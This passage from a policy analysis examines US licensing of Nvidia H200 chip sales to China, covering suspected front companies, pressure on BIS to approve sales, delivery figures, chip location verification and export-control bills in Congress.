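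Company records connect New Matrix's owner to a private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a cover for companies linked to the fund, but this is conjecture, according to a Taiwanese summary by 彭 (2026), *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*. A second approved company, Maginfra, also had an empty office. It shares patents and staff with Inspur, the server maker whose parent BIS listed in 2023, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the same investigation.

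None of this proves that either company meant to supply the PLA. A young company may have an out-of-date address, and engineers change jobs. But both companies were intermediaries, the weakest point of the old system, and the warning signs were easy to find, since anyone who visited the industrial park could have discovered the empty office. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing the checks needed to make sure buyers followed the license terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

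HardverFokusz.hu reported that about two dozen companies had received licenses. If New Matrix and Maginfra were both fronts, BIS would have missed about 8 percent of them. That would be a poor result, since BIS had far more time to vet each buyer than a distributor screening thousands of customers.

The House committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales. The committee doesn't say in its announcement that BIS approved these requests.

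#### Pressure to approve

The vetting may have been hurried. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

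If this is accurate, the approvals are weaker evidence against vetting in general. Other departments had apparently noticed problems with some of the sales, so the review worked until somebody overruled it. That it could be overruled is still a serious weakness, because an agency that decides case by case will always face pressure over individual cases. Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, and the White House wanted good relations with Beijing.

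The same diplomacy affected the lists that sellers check. As of mid-July, BIS had added no Chinese companies to its export control list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Commerce Department had held off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Under the January rule, a seller must certify that nobody in the deal is on the Entity List. If diplomacy keeps BIS from adding names, sellers can certify more deals, but the certification is less useful for screening out risky buyers.

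### How many chips arrived

BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 by May 2026, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports". He also called the quantity "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which was deciding import requests one at a time. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place to keep the chips because American export law treats it as part of China.

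By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, Reuters reported. On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne.

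These figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the quarter to October 25, and very few before July. If that money had paid for 600,000 H200s, each would have cost $4,000, which is far too little. At a more plausible $30,000 each, it would have paid for 80,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

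EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the House records mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped". The records therefore can't show whether sales to vetted buyers could replace a country-wide limit.

The risk depends heavily on how many of the approved chips are delivered. If all 879,000 reached their buyers and 1 percent leaked, the PLA would get about 8,800, enough for the large project in the earlier example. If only 80,000 arrived, the same rate would give it 800. The 1 percent rate is invented, because too few approved chips have been in China for too short a time to estimate a real one. The two H200s for Northwestern Polytechnical University may be an early case of leakage, but they could as easily have been smuggled.

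### The dispute over selling

Nvidia and the administration argue that selling to China keeps Chinese developers using American technology. In April 2026, Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). BIS similarly justified the January rule as a way to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

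This is a reasonable argument for selling chips that Chinese companies could soon replace, but it holds only if Beijing lets those companies buy them. Beijing has rationed purchases of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology, so Nvidia is unlikely to keep the customers it is allowed to serve.

Critics in both parties think the administration has been careless with export controls. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning them into a "bargaining chip" with China. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, criticized Kessler for guidance that seemed to let offshore Chinese subsidiaries keep Blackwell chips they should never have received. Kessler replied that companies without a license should report the violation, and that enforcing the existing lists was also important.

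Neither criticism shows that vetting can't work. Meeks's complaint also applies to country-wide limits, since the administration gave up part of its limit on the H20 in exchange for a share of the revenue. But outsiders can more easily see a president change a published threshold than an official approve one confidential application with little scrutiny. They learned about most of these licenses only because reporters and a committee chairman made them public.

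### Would location verification help?

Some lawmakers want AI chips to report their location. One method is to time the chip's reply to a coded message from a server whose location is known. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 kilometers to the chip's possible distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometers. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

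This would be quite good at catching chips that a buyer in Malaysia had secretly sent to China, so it would do more to strengthen the country-wide limit than to strengthen the vetted sales meant to replace it.

The location check is less useful for chips already licensed to a company in China. A 500-kilometer radius around a data center in Beijing includes many military institutes. Servers closer to the chips would narrow the search, but American officials would need a site in China to host them. The method could still expose a buyer that moved thousands of chips from Beijing to Changsha. It would not detect a PLA unit renting the chips, because they would not move.

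Chinese buyers may also refuse chips with tracking features. China's internet regulator cited American calls for such features as one of its concerns when it questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025.

### Bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips and make sellers tell BIS when they learn that a chip has been diverted. Both measures address resale, particularly through other countries, but do little to identify a military customer.

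Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to review and block a sale of powerful chips to China, much as it can with arms exports. This could help identify buyers, because committee staff might have noticed an empty office that BIS missed. The review would also make it harder for one official to overrule everybody else. But Congress has no inspectors in China, so the review would help little after the chips arrived.

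The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. This requirement resembles the supply condition BIS has already adopted and would fix none of the old failures. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate computing power that customers use over a network. BIS's November 2026 rule on rentals works through chip sales, so clearer authority over rentals would help BIS regulate operators that don't plan to buy more chips.

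The SAFE Chips Act, which senators from both parties introduced in December 2025, would block sales of advanced chips to China instead of vetting buyers. For 30 months, the Commerce Department would have to refuse licenses for chips more powerful than those China could already buy. This would essentially restore the country-wide presumption of denial.

None of these bills would get American inspectors into Chinese data centers. BIS could try to get them in by releasing chips in stages. It might license 10,000 for a company's own data center, forbid the company to rent them out, and approve the next 10,000 only after a surprise inspection. A similar threat seems to have made China more cooperative about end-use checks in 2022, so this one has some chance of working. It would have worked better then, because China's government now leaves licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong and may not mind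 much if the next batch doesn't come.
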